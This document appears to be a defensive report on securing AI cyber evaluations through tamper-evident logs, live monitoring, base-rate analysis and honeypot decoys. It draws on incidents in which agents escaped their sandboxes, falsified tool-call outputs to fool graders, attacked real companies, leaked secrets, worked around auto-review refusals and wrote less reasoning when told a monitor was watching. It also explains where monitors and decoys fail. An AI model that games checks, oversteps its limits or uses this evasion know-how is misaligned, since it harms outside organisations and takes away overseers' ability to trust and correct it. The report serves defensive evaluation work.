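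In a toy version, each entry is a three-digit number, the megabytes that left the sandbox in one minute, and H takes the remainder after division by 97. The chain starts from 00. The first entry is 120, so the first hash is the remainder of 00120, which is 23. The second entry is 845, so the second hash is the remainder of 23845, which is 80. An intruder later changes 845 to 045 to hide a large transfer.

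| Entry | Original value | Original hash | Value after the change | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 23 | 120 | 23 |
| 2 | 845 | 80 | 045 | 56 |
| 3 | 300 | 81 | 300 | 40 |

If the intruder changes only the entry, the stored hash of 80 no longer matches the recalculated 56. A more careful intruder also replaces the later hashes, so the file looks consistent again. But the file now ends in 40 instead of 81, and an evaluator who copied the 81 somewhere safe will notice.

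With the chain, the evaluator therefore still needs storage out of the agent's reach, but only for one short value, which it can copy there every minute or so. An intruder could still rewrite entries added since the last copy. The intruder could also cut those entries off the end without breaking the chain, so each copy should include the number of entries. If the original entries are gone, the chain shows that somebody changed the log but can't restore them.

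A real system needs a much better hash function than this one. Changing 845 to 069 leaves the toy hash at 80, so that change would go unnoticed. With a modern function such as SHA-256, whose output has 256 bits, nobody knows a practical way to find a replacement entry with the same hash.

Even a perfect chain can't show that an entry was true when the system wrote it. If the sandbox sends 845 megabytes but reports 45, the chain will preserve the false number.

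On 13 July, after one agent on OpenAI's message board accidentally impersonated another, the agents began signing messages cryptographically. METR counted at least 19 agents that published keys, and 429 signed messages. A signature can tie a message to a key, but it doesn't show that the content is true. It also helps only if someone checks it, and METR found an agent that seemed to rely on a signature without checking it.

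### Comparing two records

An evaluator can catch a false entry by comparing it with a record from a different source. Suppose that the transcript and the host record in the example setup contain the following:

| Time | Transcript | Host record |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | The agent lists the files in its folder, and the output contains three names | No listing runs, but a program starts and connects to the package mirror |
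| 14:02:15 | The agent creates a file called notes.txt, and the output reports success | No file with that name appears |

At least one of the records must be false or incomplete, but comparing them doesn't show which. A third record can help. If the network log also has a connection to the mirror at 14:02:10, the transcript is probably the false one.

The second row resembles an event at OpenAI that METR describes. An agent tested a falsified tool call with a command that should have created a file, but the file did not appear and the output was false. A host record from a sensor outside the agent's control could have exposed the mismatch.

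The harness and the host sensor need to produce independent records. If both rely on a program inside a virtual machine that the agent controls, the agent may be able to falsify both records. The records also need accurate timestamps and a shared label for each run.

OpenAI's transcripts would have been difficult to use in this way. The copies METR received had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the missing times within its time and computing limits. METR estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock, and checked the method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls. Most of the estimates were accurate, but estimated times are a weak basis for matching a command to a process that lasts a fraction of a second.

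Comparing records would also produce false alarms. Installing one software package can start hundreds of processes that the transcript doesn't list individually. An evaluator would probably do better to look for specific contradictions, such as a missing file or an unexplained network connection, than to require every process to match a tool call.

### Did the agents alter their transcripts?

The agents mistakenly believed that the grader would check how they had obtained the flag, which gave them a reason to tamper with their transcripts. METR found that at least 20 percent of the agents it studied showed clear interest in doing so, and it thinks this is an underestimate. Earlier estimates were around 50 percent, but they used looser criteria and included some other ways of tampering with the grader.

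At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7 percent, contained falsified tool calls, so they did not accurately show what had run or what output it had produced. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests. In one, a command that should have printed one word appeared to have printed another. METR found no agent that falsified tool calls on a large scale or to achieve a further goal.

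The true number is probably somewhat higher, because METR's search missed several cases that METR found in other ways. But METR mainly studied agents that had used the message board, through which the method spread, so the rate among the tens of thousands of other agents was probably much lower. At least 30 agents had already falsified a tool call by the end of 9 July, the day after the board opened.

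Many agents edited logs inside their containers, but this did not affect the transcripts, which OpenAI recorded by a separate mechanism. The agents usually realised that the local logs were not the ones that mattered. METR found no case of an agent successfully changing an earlier entry in its real transcript, which is good evidence for keeping the log outside the container.

OpenAI's own report, published the same day, is more favourable. OpenAI states that no tampering attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately receive. METR, however, writes that agents altered outputs in the transcripts it received from OpenAI.

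Both statements can be true if OpenAI means that no agent changed the log after the harness recorded it. The log would then be an accurate record of what the sandbox returned, even though some of that was false. Both can also be true if OpenAI's monitors use different records from the ones METR received. But if the monitors read the same transcripts and OpenAI means that these contained nothing false, METR's 96 cases contradict OpenAI's statement.

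The first reading seems the most likely, because METR found no successful edits to earlier entries. It is also less reassuring than OpenAI's wording suggests, because false output in an intact log can still mislead a monitor. The practical effect in July was probably small, because the falsified calls were only tests.

It is harder to know whether METR missed more sophisticated cases, because it worked mainly from transcripts and the message board, and successful falsification might leave no sign in a transcript. METR argues that agents would probably have passed through intermediate stages between crude tests and perfect concealment, and it found no examples of those stages. Setting up a falsified call also left traces in the transcript. Comparing a sample of transcripts with host records would be a stronger test.

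### Missing records

Some of the agents' activity is missing from the transcripts, although nobody falsified them. Containers sometimes reset to an earlier state, which erased the agent's recent memory and the recent part of its transcript. One agent found messages on the board that it had written but could not remember sending. METR estimates that resets removed the record of about 3 to 4 percent of the agents' activity after they found the board. Some agents tried to cause resets, but METR saw no evidence that they had succeeded by 13 July.

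If the log were an append-only transcript, a reset would add an entry and leave the earlier ones in place. The evaluator would still have a record of the past hour even if the agent lost its memory of it.

Other transcripts ended too early. METR could estimate how much was missing because it had a second record, the message board. It took 100 random messages and searched the transcripts for the action that posted each one. It found the exact action for 93, a likely author but no exact action for six, and neither for one. METR concluded that it had transcripts for slightly more than 90 percent of the activity on the board. Given the sample size, the share of all messages it could trace to an exact action could plausibly be from 86 to 97 percent.

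The same method had exposed a much larger gap earlier in the investigation. OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. By tracing messages from the board, METR and OpenAI found that these transcripts contained only about 30 percent of the relevant activity. OpenAI then ran a simpler search for every agent that had used the board. Without the board, the investigators might not have realised how much they were missing.

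Evaluators also have to decide how long to keep records. Thirty days would probably be far too short, since Anthropic's oldest incident went unnoticed for about three months. AISI is now auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour, which it can do only where the records still exist. Preserving evidence before a rebuild matters as much as the normal retention period. In July, OpenAI preserved the compromised mirror's storage before the rebuild.

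Storage costs are a poor reason to delete transcripts. If the 1,300 transcripts averaged five million tokens each, at about four characters per token, they would take up roughly 26 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Complete copies of network traffic are much larger, so an evaluator might keep them for a few weeks and keep the short flow records for years.

### Too much to read

Reading the records is much harder than storing them. One person reading 250 words a minute would need about 160 working years to read those 1,300 transcripts. A model could process them in under 20 minutes at 400 million tokens a minute, the highest rate that OpenAI allowed METR. Hugging Face also analysed its intrusion largely with AI.

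This speed was expensive and didn't remove the need for human judgement. METR used about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI in six days, and its analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages that people had to check. Its first search for deception missed the falsified tool calls. METR found them only on its third visit, in mid-August, more than a month after they happened. The evidence had been in the log, but measuring how common the tampering was required a search aimed specifically at it.

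Investigators may also be unable to trust the model that reads the logs. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was one of the two models in the attack. METR saw no sign that the model had lied in its analysis but wasn't confident that it would have noticed. Using a second model from another developer, and having people read a random sample in full, would reduce this risk at a fairly modest cost.

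## What can live monitoring see, and can it stop a run in time?

Live monitoring means that a program or a model examines the records as they arrive, so that someone can halt a run while it is still going, which is impossible if nobody reads the transcript until months later. It would probably have caught many of the agents in the 2026 incidents, because they wrote openly about what they were doing. But in a cyber evaluation it can raise many false alarms, since hacking is the assigned task. OpenAI's newest model also puts less of its reasoning into words than its predecessor did, so monitors have less of it to read.

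### What a monitor can examine

The simplest monitors apply rules to network and identity records, for example by raising an alert whenever a container contacts an address outside the test network. Anomaly detection is more flexible because it compares current activity with the normal level and reports large departures, such as a sudden jump in the data leaving a server. These monitors are cheap to run, respond quickly and don't depend on what the agent writes about itself. The alerts that OpenAI and AISI received in June and July all came from general monitoring of this sort.

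Such alerts reveal little about the purpose of the activity, though. On 27 June, people had to trace the port sweep to ExploitGym before they knew that agents had caused it.

A language model can go further by reading the agent's tool calls and their outputs. It may detect, for example, that an ordinary-looking request to the package mirror is an attempt to reach another server. But it can be hard to tell from actions alone whether an agent acted by mistake or on purpose.

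OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring a model's chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. The monitor can be less capable than the agent. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes an early version of the method, and the paper behind it, *CoT Monitoring*, showed that GPT-4o could effectively monitor a stronger model, o3-mini, for cheating on coding tasks.

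OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares these options in tests of GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model OpenAI released in September 2026. One monitor receives only the task and the chain of thought, another receives only the task and the actions, and a "full-context" monitor receives everything. OpenAI uses the full-context monitor in practice.

Rereading the whole transcript after every step takes a lot of compute. If a run has 500 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens, the full transcript is a million tokens long, but a monitor that rereads it from the start after every step would process about 250 million tokens. Storing intermediate results can greatly reduce the compute needed. A monitor can instead read each step alone, but it may miss a plan spread over many steps that each look harmless.

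OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It also monitors outside customers' use of Astra with tools, despite what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as a "significant compute cost".

### Blocking an action or raising an alert

A blocking monitor checks an action before the harness runs it. OpenAI's auto-review does this for commands that need elevated permissions, and either asks the user or refuses if a command looks risky. An alerting monitor lets the action run and notifies somebody if the action looks wrong.

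Blocking each tool call until it is reviewed slows the run. If an agent makes 500 calls and each review takes four seconds, the reviews add about 33 minutes. Reviewing only the riskiest 5 percent of calls would cut the delay to under two minutes, but it requires a way to identify them first.

Blocking can also distort the result. If the reviewer wrongly refuses 1 percent of legitimate actions, a run of 500 such actions will have five wrong refusals on average, and more than 99 percent of runs will have at least one. A low score might then reflect the reviewer's mistakes instead of the agent's ability. An evaluator can avoid most of this distortion by blocking only actions aimed outside the test network, since no legitimate solution needs them.

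An agent can also learn from a refusal where the boundary is, and some agents look for a way round it. OpenAI tested this with runs that began just after auto-review had refused an action and told the agent not to try anything similar. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5 percent of runs. It usually retried a similar command, but in 0.3 percent of cases it exploited gaps in a poorly configured review system. Astra never tried to get round the refusal. In another test, where the obstacle was a warning or error message in the environment, Sol looked for another way to do the same thing in 64 percent of runs and Astra in 19 percent. A blocked action should also raise an alert, because the agent may keep trying.

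Alerting lets the run continue, but it works only if people respond faster than the agent acts. OpenAI's timeline for 11 July shows how little time they can have. An agent prepared the file for its first successful attack on Hugging Face's servers at 03:12 UTC and uploaded it at 04:35. Three minutes later the attack exposed secrets from one of the servers, and by 05:04 they were on the message board.

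Since the incident, OpenAI has aimed to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting a serious problem, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30. If those targets had applied on 11 July and a monitor had flagged the preparation of the file, the pause would have come by 04:12, 26 minutes before the secrets leaked. If the monitor had flagged only the upload, the pause could have come as late as 05:35, half an hour after other agents could read the secrets.

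An alerting monitor therefore has to recognise preparations for an upload, when the evidence is weaker and false alarms are more likely, while a blocking monitor can wait for the upload itself. Blocking seems better for actions that are both irreversible and clearly outside the test, such as sending data to an unknown server. An alert distorts the measurement less, which makes it the better choice for ambiguous actions inside the test network.

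### Permitted and forbidden hacking

Most security monitoring looks for hostile behaviour. In a cyber evaluation, the evaluator has asked for hostile behaviour, so the monitor has to check whether the agent is attacking the right target by permitted means.

In Anthropic's most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company with the same name as the fictional target. According to Anthropic, the agents in its three incidents used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. The same commands would have been acceptable against the simulated target, so a monitor that looked only for dangerous commands would have had to flag nearly every run or none. A monitor with a list of the exercise's addresses could have distinguished the real company from the simulated target.

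The monitor therefore needs a description of the scope that lists the machines the agent may attack, the methods it may use and the outside services it may contact. Anthropic's prompt set no such limits, so a monitor that relied on it would have had little basis for judging the agent's actions. But the prompt did rule out internet access, so a monitor could at least have flagged any successful internet connection as contradicting the prompt.

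OpenAI wrote a description of this kind for a version of ExploitGym in which it planted a second, forbidden target. A model checked the agents' reasoning for signs that they were behaving well only because they had noticed the test, and OpenAI told the model which target was authorised and which was planted. The description was easy to write because OpenAI had built the forbidden target. In July, agents found routes that nobody had thought to forbid, so it is safer to list what the agent may do and send everything else for review than to list what is forbidden.

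AISI allowed its agents to use the open internet, so a monitor could not have relied on a list of addresses alone. Downloading a tool from GitHub was acceptable, but creating a fake identity there to get malicious code approved was not. To tell the two apart, a monitor would have had to read what the agent was posting.

Even a fairly precise rule leaves borderline cases. In one of OpenAI's tests, the agent needed the user's consent before certain actions, and a monitor had to judge whether the agent had complied. The monitor and the grader sometimes disagreed about which file operation needed consent. In two cases that the monitor missed, it was unclear whether steps such as saving a draft or clicking a button labelled "Compare" needed consent.

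Reading an agent's reasoning may help less than the incidents suggest. An alert on doubts about whether the systems were real would have flagged all six of Anthropic's bad runs, but such doubts may also be common in harmless runs. AISI tested Astra on simulated hacking challenges where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. In a subset of runs that were especially likely to go out of scope, Astra considered the scope every time, and it often considered whether the environment was simulated. An alert triggered by such thoughts alone would therefore give the evaluator very little information. The monitor has to detect when the agent decides to go ahead despite these doubts.

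### The base-rate problem

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when bad runs are rare. Let p be the share of runs that are bad, r the monitor's recall (the share of bad runs it flags) and f its false-positive rate (the share of good runs it flags). The share of alarms that are true is then

rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

Anthropic found 6 bad runs in 141,006. A monitor that checked every run with a recall of 95 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 percent would flag, on average, 5.7 of the bad runs and 1,410 of the 141,000 good ones, so only about one alarm in 250 would be true. These rates are assumptions, since Anthropic had no such monitor, but they would be respectable for a hard judgement.

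For half the alarms to be true, the monitor could raise only 5.7 false alarms in 141,000 good runs, a false-positive rate of 0.004 percent, or about one in 25,000.

| False-positive rate | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,410 | 5.7 | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 141 | 5.7 | 4% |
| 0.01% | 14 | 5.7 | 29% |
| 0.004% | 5.7 | 5.7 | 50% |

Better recall hardly helps, because a monitor that caught all six bad runs would add 0.3 true alarms to the 5.7 and still raise the 1,410 false ones. Stefan Axelsson made this argument about computer security in 1999, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and Its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He concluded that an intrusion detection system is limited more by how well it can suppress false alarms than by how well it can recognise attacks.

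False alarms are a much smaller problem where bad runs are common. AISI found out-of-scope actions in 10 of its 122 runs. Across all 122, the same hypothetical monitor would have raised about nine or ten true alarms and only one false alarm.

A clearer prompt can make attacks rarer, which also makes each alarm less likely to be true. In AISI's simulated challenges, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the prompt didn't mention whether the internet was in scope, and in 2 of 500 when the prompt more explicitly ruled it out. With the same hypothetical monitor, about 93 percent of alarms would be true in the first case and 28 percent in the second. The clearer prompt is still better, but staff who get used to false alarms may dismiss a real one.

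False alarms also add up if the monitor judges single actions instead of whole runs. In a run of 200 actions, a false-positive rate of 0.005 percent per action becomes about 1 percent per run. A developer who reports a tiny error rate may be measuring it per action, so it's important to check the unit.

A monitor with a 1 percent false-positive rate can still be useful. At 15 minutes each, dismissing 1,410 false alarms would take one person about 350 hours, or nine working weeks. A large developer could easily spare that time to find three break-ins at real companies. But the same monitor would be a poor basis for waking people at night or stopping runs automatically.

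A second check can reduce the number of false alarms. Suppose another monitor, with the same error rates but unrelated mistakes, re-examines every flagged run. About 14 false alarms and 5.4 true ones remain, so more than a quarter are true. In practice the gain would be smaller, because if both monitors are language models, the same transcripts are likely to confuse both. OpenAI's system has at least two layers, with the first tuned to miss as little as possible. The system then gives each problem a priority and pages the security team only for those with the highest priority.

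### OpenAI's claims about its monitors

OpenAI says that if its current chain-of-thought monitoring had been running in July, it would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face.

The monitor would quite plausibly have caught something, since hundreds of agents took part and many wrote openly that they were going beyond their task. Even a poor monitor with only a 5 percent chance of flagging any one agent would have had about a 92 percent chance of flagging at least one of 50 agents on the message board, if those chances were independent. The agents wrote in similar ways, so the chances weren't independent, but a monitor needs to catch only one member of a group to reveal the rest. Anthropic's incidents involved one to four runs each, so a monitor would have had far fewer chances to flag a problem.

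An alarm "more than a day before" the secrets leaked might have saved Hugging Face, but not the customer whose system, rented from Modal, the agents had also entered. The secrets leaked early on 11 July, so the alarm could have come as late as early on 10 July. The agents had been back on the internet since just after midnight on 8 July, and by 08:30 on 9 July they were running commands in the Modal customer's system. If the alarm had come on 8 July, OpenAI could have claimed more than two days, so the phrase may well mean 9 July or later.

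OpenAI also acknowledges using what it learned from the investigation to improve its monitors' recall for the kinds of behaviour in the incident. A monitor tuned on one incident should do well on that incident, so a fairer test would use transcripts that played no part in its design, such as Anthropic's or AISI's.

Its claim includes no false-alarm figure, which matters because a monitor that paged staff about every ExploitGym run would also have caught the attack. Staff would soon have switched such a monitor off. Paging staff also doesn't stop a run by itself. On 27 June, staff investigated a genuine alert, understood roughly what the agents were doing and let them continue.

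OpenAI's other claim, that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions, also rests on runs from the incident itself. Flagging most of them is sufficient if a flag alerts someone, because only one alert per run is needed. But if a flag only blocks the action, a persistent agent can keep trying until it finds one that the reviewer misses.

It is also unclear which actions auto-review would have received in a live run. In Codex, it reviews calls that need elevated permissions, but every agent already had permission to contact the package mirror. Auto-review may detect an attack through the mirror when given the transcript, but might never receive the request during a live run.

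OpenAI's *Path to Astra* makes the strongest claim, that the production safeguards of the time would have prevented the incident altogether. This is probably true because, according to OpenAI's technical report, the safeguards would have flagged the agents' high-risk ExploitGym output as unsafe. But they would then have stopped the test as well as the attack, which makes the claim much less useful. Anthropic's statement that its public safeguards would have blocked the behaviour in its own incidents has the same limitation.

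Based on OpenAI's evidence, a chain-of-thought monitor on these evaluations would probably have shortened the incident considerably. That evidence can't show how well the monitor would work in the next incident or how often it would interrupt harmless work.

### What developers have measured

No one seems to have published a false-positive rate for a live monitor on a cyber evaluation. The closest figures come from OpenAI's monitoring of its own employees' coding agents. To compare Astra with Sol before release, OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from this internal traffic. For each task, it kept the conversation so far and had both models generate the next turn, while another model simulated the tools' responses. Its monitor then rated each result for misbehaviour from 0 to 4.

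Severity 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system or uploading credentials to an unapproved service. The monitor rated 34 of Astra's results (0.063 percent) and 73 of Sol's (0.135 percent) at severity 3 or higher. It rated about 14 percent of Astra's results and 19 percent of Sol's at 1 or 2. Severity 4 means the behaviour is part of a broader misaligned plan. No result in this test received that rating, and OpenAI says that in other settings it has appeared only as a false positive or in artificial tests of the monitor.

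OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 34 flags were correct, but even if all of them were wrong, the false-positive rate at severity 3 would be about 0.063 percent. At that rate, Anthropic's 141,006 runs would produce about 90 false alarms instead of 1,410. If the monitor also raised an alarm at severity 1 or 2, there would be more than 19,000.

These estimates are almost certainly too favourable for cyber evaluations. OpenAI's monitor judged one turn of an ordinary coding conversation, where an attack on a server stands out. In a hacking test, it would have to judge hundreds of steps that all look like attacks. The simulation also has no recall figure, because nobody knows how many serious actions the monitor missed.

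OpenAI measures both missed detections and false alarms in a separate set of tests. An agent performs a task, and a monitor answers a question about it, such as whether a hint influenced the agent's answer or whether the agent cheated on a coding problem. OpenAI compares the monitor's answers with the known truth and reports a score called g-mean², the true-positive rate multiplied by the true-negative rate (one minus the false-positive rate).

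This score is useful for comparing models but doesn't show the base-rate problem. With a recall of 95 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the score is 0.94. If the false-positive rate falls to 0.004 percent, the score rises only to 0.95, although in Anthropic's case the share of true alarms would rise from one in 250 to one in two. For a live monitor, the number of alarms per thousand runs and the share that turned out to be real would be more informative to publish.

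The tests also show that reading an agent's reasoning can cause false alarms, because the monitor reads many ideas that the agent goes on to reject. On coding tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, the monitor flagged some of Sol's innocent runs because Sol had tried a hack and then removed it.

Long transcripts are another source of error. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research complaining that the AI analysis of the incident was often wrong or left out key details. This casts somewhat less doubt on chain-of-thought monitoring than Fortune concludes, because explaining what hundreds of agents did over a week is much harder than spotting that one of them is attacking the wrong server. But the errors are a good reason for a person to check serious alarms against the transcript instead of relying on the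 monitor's summary.

### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Monitors that read the chain of thought depend on the agent putting its plans into words. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that read only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning. The full-context monitor, which also received the actions, generally did worse on Astra too. The main reason is that Astra writes shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly so, and leaves out evidence that the monitors need. Most of the gap closed when Astra reasoned for longer.

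On the impossible coding tasks, Astra often described a workaround as ordinary code cleanup, while Sol wrote more openly that it was getting around a restriction. OpenAI doesn't consider this proof of deliberate concealment, but a monitor that searches for admissions will find fewer from Astra.

Monitors that read only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, partly because Astra's final answers more often mentioned what had influenced them. Some of the improvement is less reassuring, because in one test both models leaked the same confidential figures and monitors caught Astra more often because it hid the figures more clumsily.

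The concern about Astra's reasoning is based on two abilities. The first is controllability, which is how well a model follows instructions about what its chain of thought should look like. A model with this ability could in principle leave out whatever a monitor looks for. In an example OpenAI published, Astra was told to think about anything except the question. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered a history question correctly. The second ability is solving problems without writing any reasoning.

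| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Followed an instruction about its reasoning, for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Followed an instruction about its reasoning (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| Length of maths problem it solves half the time without written reasoning (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

AISI warns that the last figure for Astra may be too high, because the model may have been trained on some of the problems. AISI also found that control weakens as reasoning gets longer, which suggests that a long and complicated attack would still leave readable traces.

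Knowing about a monitor can change what the model writes. OpenAI instructed Astra to attack the forbidden target in its version of ExploitGym and examined the runs in which the attack succeeded. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught every one of these attacks when the prompt didn't mention a monitor. When the prompt mentioned such a monitor, without asking Astra to hide anything, Astra wrote much less and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. Some successful attacks contained no written reasoning. The full-context monitor still caught all of them, since the commands make an attack on that target obvious.

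OpenAI is still looking for the cause of the change. One known danger is training on the reasoning itself. OpenAI found in March 2025 research that penalising "bad thoughts" didn't stop most misbehaviour and taught models to hide their intentions. It has also accidentally graded chains of thought while training earlier models, which it found probably had no substantial effect on monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* concluded that the evidence removed about 80 percent of the concern the mistake would otherwise have raised. OpenAI is fairly confident that Astra's training involved no significant direct grading of this kind. It has noticed that controllability and the ability to work without written reasoning both grew during training.

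If that link holds, monitorability may keep falling as models become more capable, even if developers never penalise a thought. *Astra is hard to monitor*, an essay on LessWrong, quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI as writing that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing". OpenAI expects that a similar decline in future generations of models would soon make it much less confident that it can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It says it won't accept a decline beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that a model is well aligned, but its system card doesn't define the limit. It is studying alternatives, including monitors that examine the model's internal activity instead of its text.

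Outside evaluators may lose access to an agent's reasoning sooner than developers do. AISI planned to monitor its cyber evaluations partly by reading the chain-of-thought summaries that OpenAI supplies through its public interface. In its tests of Astra, up to 80 percent of those summaries were missing from long simulated hacking runs. Without them, an outside monitor must rely on the agent's actions and a clear statement of what the agent is allowed to attack.

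## Do tripwires, canary files and honeypot hosts work on AI agents?

Decoys avoid one of the main problems with live monitoring, which is that someone has to read a transcript and judge whether an agent is hacking the right target. In the few published experiments, AI agents trigger decoys, mostly when the decoys are directly in their path. But the clearest of these experiments used small models, and there seems to be no public figure for how often decoys detect a frontier agent that has left its sandbox.

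### Three devices in the example setup

The simplest device is a watched file. In the example setup, the evaluator could choose the file on the virtual machine that stores the administrators' scrambled passwords. The evaluator sets the virtual machine's kernel to report every attempt to open it, and lists the few system programs that normally do. The agent can't see this file from inside the container. If it gets out and opens the file, the kernel reports the time and the program responsible, and a sensor forwards the report to the log store, which raises an alert. An agent with full control of the virtual machine could switch the sensor off, but it would have to do so before opening the file.

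A decoy credential works without a sensor in the sandbox. The evaluator creates a cloud account with no permissions, gives it a password that appears nowhere else, and writes the password into a configuration file on the virtual machine. When somebody tries to log in with it, the cloud provider's login service rejects the attempt, records where it came from and alerts the evaluator. An agent that controls the whole sandbox can't suppress this alert, because the login service runs outside it. If each run gets a different password, the alert also identifies which run the password came from. That would help with a message board like the one at OpenAI, where agents used credentials that other agents had found.

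A decoy host sits on the network just outside the part the agent may use. The evaluator could put a machine beside the package mirror, name it like a backup server and have it run a login service that nothing else contacts. The firewall lets the agent's container reach only the mirror and the target, so an agent that stays within its limits never contacts the decoy, but one that has taken over the mirror can. If that agent scans for other machines, as OpenAI's agents did in June, the decoy receives a connection and raises an alert. The decoy should have no route to other machines, because an escaped agent could otherwise use it to attack them.

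Defenders have used tripwires, canary files and honeypots against human intruders for more than twenty years. *PHANTOM* (2026), a paper on tailoring decoys to an organisation, credits the researcher Spitzner with formalising the honeytoken, which can be a fake account, file, database record or credential. It also describes Juels and Rivest's proposal to mix decoy passwords, called honeywords, into a password database. Someone who steals and cracks the database can't tell which passwords are decoys without trying them, and trying a decoy sets off an alert.

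### Canary strings and honeypot tests

A canary string is a unique sequence of characters that benchmark creators put in a benchmark's files. Model developers can search their training data for the string and remove the files that contain it, or check whether a model has memorised it. Unlike a canary file, a canary string does not trigger an alert when an agent reads it during a run.

A honeypot test is an experiment that tempts a model to misbehave and measures how often it does. Examples are Anthropic's Siren test and the version of ExploitGym in which OpenAI planted a forbidden target. A honeypot host is added to a run that has some other purpose, and it produces an alert instead of a misbehavior rate.

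METR uses "tripwire" in a second sense, for devices that OpenAI's agents set up themselves to try to learn how the grader treated an agent's submission.

### Why decoys cause more false alarms in a hacking test

In an ordinary company network, decoys cause few false alarms because employees have no reason to log in to a fake backup server. In a capture-the-flag exercise, however, the evaluator tells the agent to look for a secret, so a good solver should open a file called passwords.txt. If 90 percent of honest agents opened a decoy file in the container, a set of runs as large as the one Anthropic reviewed would produce about 127,000 false alarms, far more than a sensible monitor would.

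Agents may take bait even when nobody has asked them to hack. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) describes a trial in which six AI agents used the same test network. Five played attackers. The sixth was a legitimate user with a working key in its instructions, but it fetched a page that contained a decoy key, chose that key over its own and lost its access. In another trial, with a different model, the legitimate agent saw the decoy key and left it alone. Two trials are too few to tell how common the mistake is, but they show that the usual assumption that only an intruder would touch a decoy can fail with AI agents.

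One way to reduce such mistakes is to keep real credentials out of the agent's view. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) describes a design in which the software that runs the agent's tools holds the real credentials and the agent sees only decoys. The agent never needs to write out a credential, so a decoy in its output means something is leaking. But the design doesn't cover credentials that an agent passes in its tool calls, which is where a hacking agent would use them.

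### Which signals mean the most

An evaluator who plants a decoy credential may see the agent read it, the agent try to use it from inside the sandbox, or somebody use it from outside. What each event means depends on where the decoy was.

| Event | Decoy inside the container | Decoy on the virtual machine |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads it | Very weak evidence, since honest solvers read everything | Strong evidence that the agent has left the container |
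| Somebody uses it from inside the sandbox | Some evidence, though the agent may think the credential belongs to the exercise | Strong evidence that the agent has left the container and is looking for more access |
| Somebody uses it from outside the sandbox | Strong evidence that the credential, and probably the agent, has found a way out | The strongest evidence, since both boundaries have failed |

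Reading a decoy file is the weakest signal because an agent can do it unintentionally. A command that searches a whole disk for the word "password" will read every decoy on it. Using a decoy credential is a stronger signal because the agent has to pick it out, decide that it is worth trying and find a service that might accept it.

Use of a decoy credential from outside the sandbox shows that the credential has left it, but not that the agent is the one using it. In July some agents published stolen data in public places, where a stranger or an automated scanner could have found a decoy and tried it.

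In a hacking test, opening a decoy is much stronger evidence that the agent broke the rules if the decoy is outside the permitted boundary. The agent may open any file in its container, but it isn't allowed on the virtual machine at all. A central store of secrets is another good place for decoys, because each legitimate program reads only its own entries. A few decoys in OpenAI's cloud credential store would probably have raised an alert soon after agents began reading secrets there on 19 July.

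Decoys might also have warned OpenAI earlier. Two agents took over their virtual machines on 9 July, ten days before the alert that led OpenAI to the cause. A watched file or a decoy credential could have caught them if they looked around. OpenAI's agents were in the habit of testing what they found. According to OpenAI, the agent that found Hugging Face credentials on 10 July confirmed that the accounts could write to the platform before sharing the credentials. Another agent reported to the board that a pair of cloud storage keys worked.

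Decoys would have been much less useful at Anthropic and AISI, because the agents there had open internet access and went straight to real systems. They had no reason to pass a decoy on the internal network.

### How likely is an agent to hit a decoy?

Suppose that an agent finds 20 credentials on the virtual machine, 4 of them decoys, and tries 5 at random. There are C(20,5) = 15,504 ways to choose 5 credentials from 20, and C(16,5) = 4,368 of them contain no decoy. The probability that the agent tries at least one decoy is therefore

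1 − C(16,5)/C(20,5) = 1 − 4,368/15,504 ≈ 72%

If the agent recognises and avoids three of the four decoys, it chooses 5 of the remaining 17 credentials, only one of which is a decoy. The probability that it picks a decoy falls to 5/17, or about 29 percent. The evaluator can make up for this by planting more decoys. If the agent recognises three in four, planting 16 decoys instead of 4 leaves 4 unrecognised decoys alongside the 16 real credentials, which brings the probability back to 72 percent.

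The number of credentials the agent tries matters as much as its ability to recognise decoys. Suppose it tries the 20 credentials, 4 of which are decoys, in random order. If every real credential gives the agent what it wants, it will stop after the first success, so it hits a decoy only if it tries one first, which has a probability of 20 percent. If only one of the 16 real credentials is useful and the agent keeps trying until it finds it, the agent avoids the decoys only by trying the useful credential before all four of them. The probability of that is 1 in 5, so the agent hits at least one decoy with a probability of 80 percent.

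Decoys should therefore work best where real credentials are scarce. If the evaluator removes every real credential from the virtual machine, any credential the agent tries there will be a decoy.

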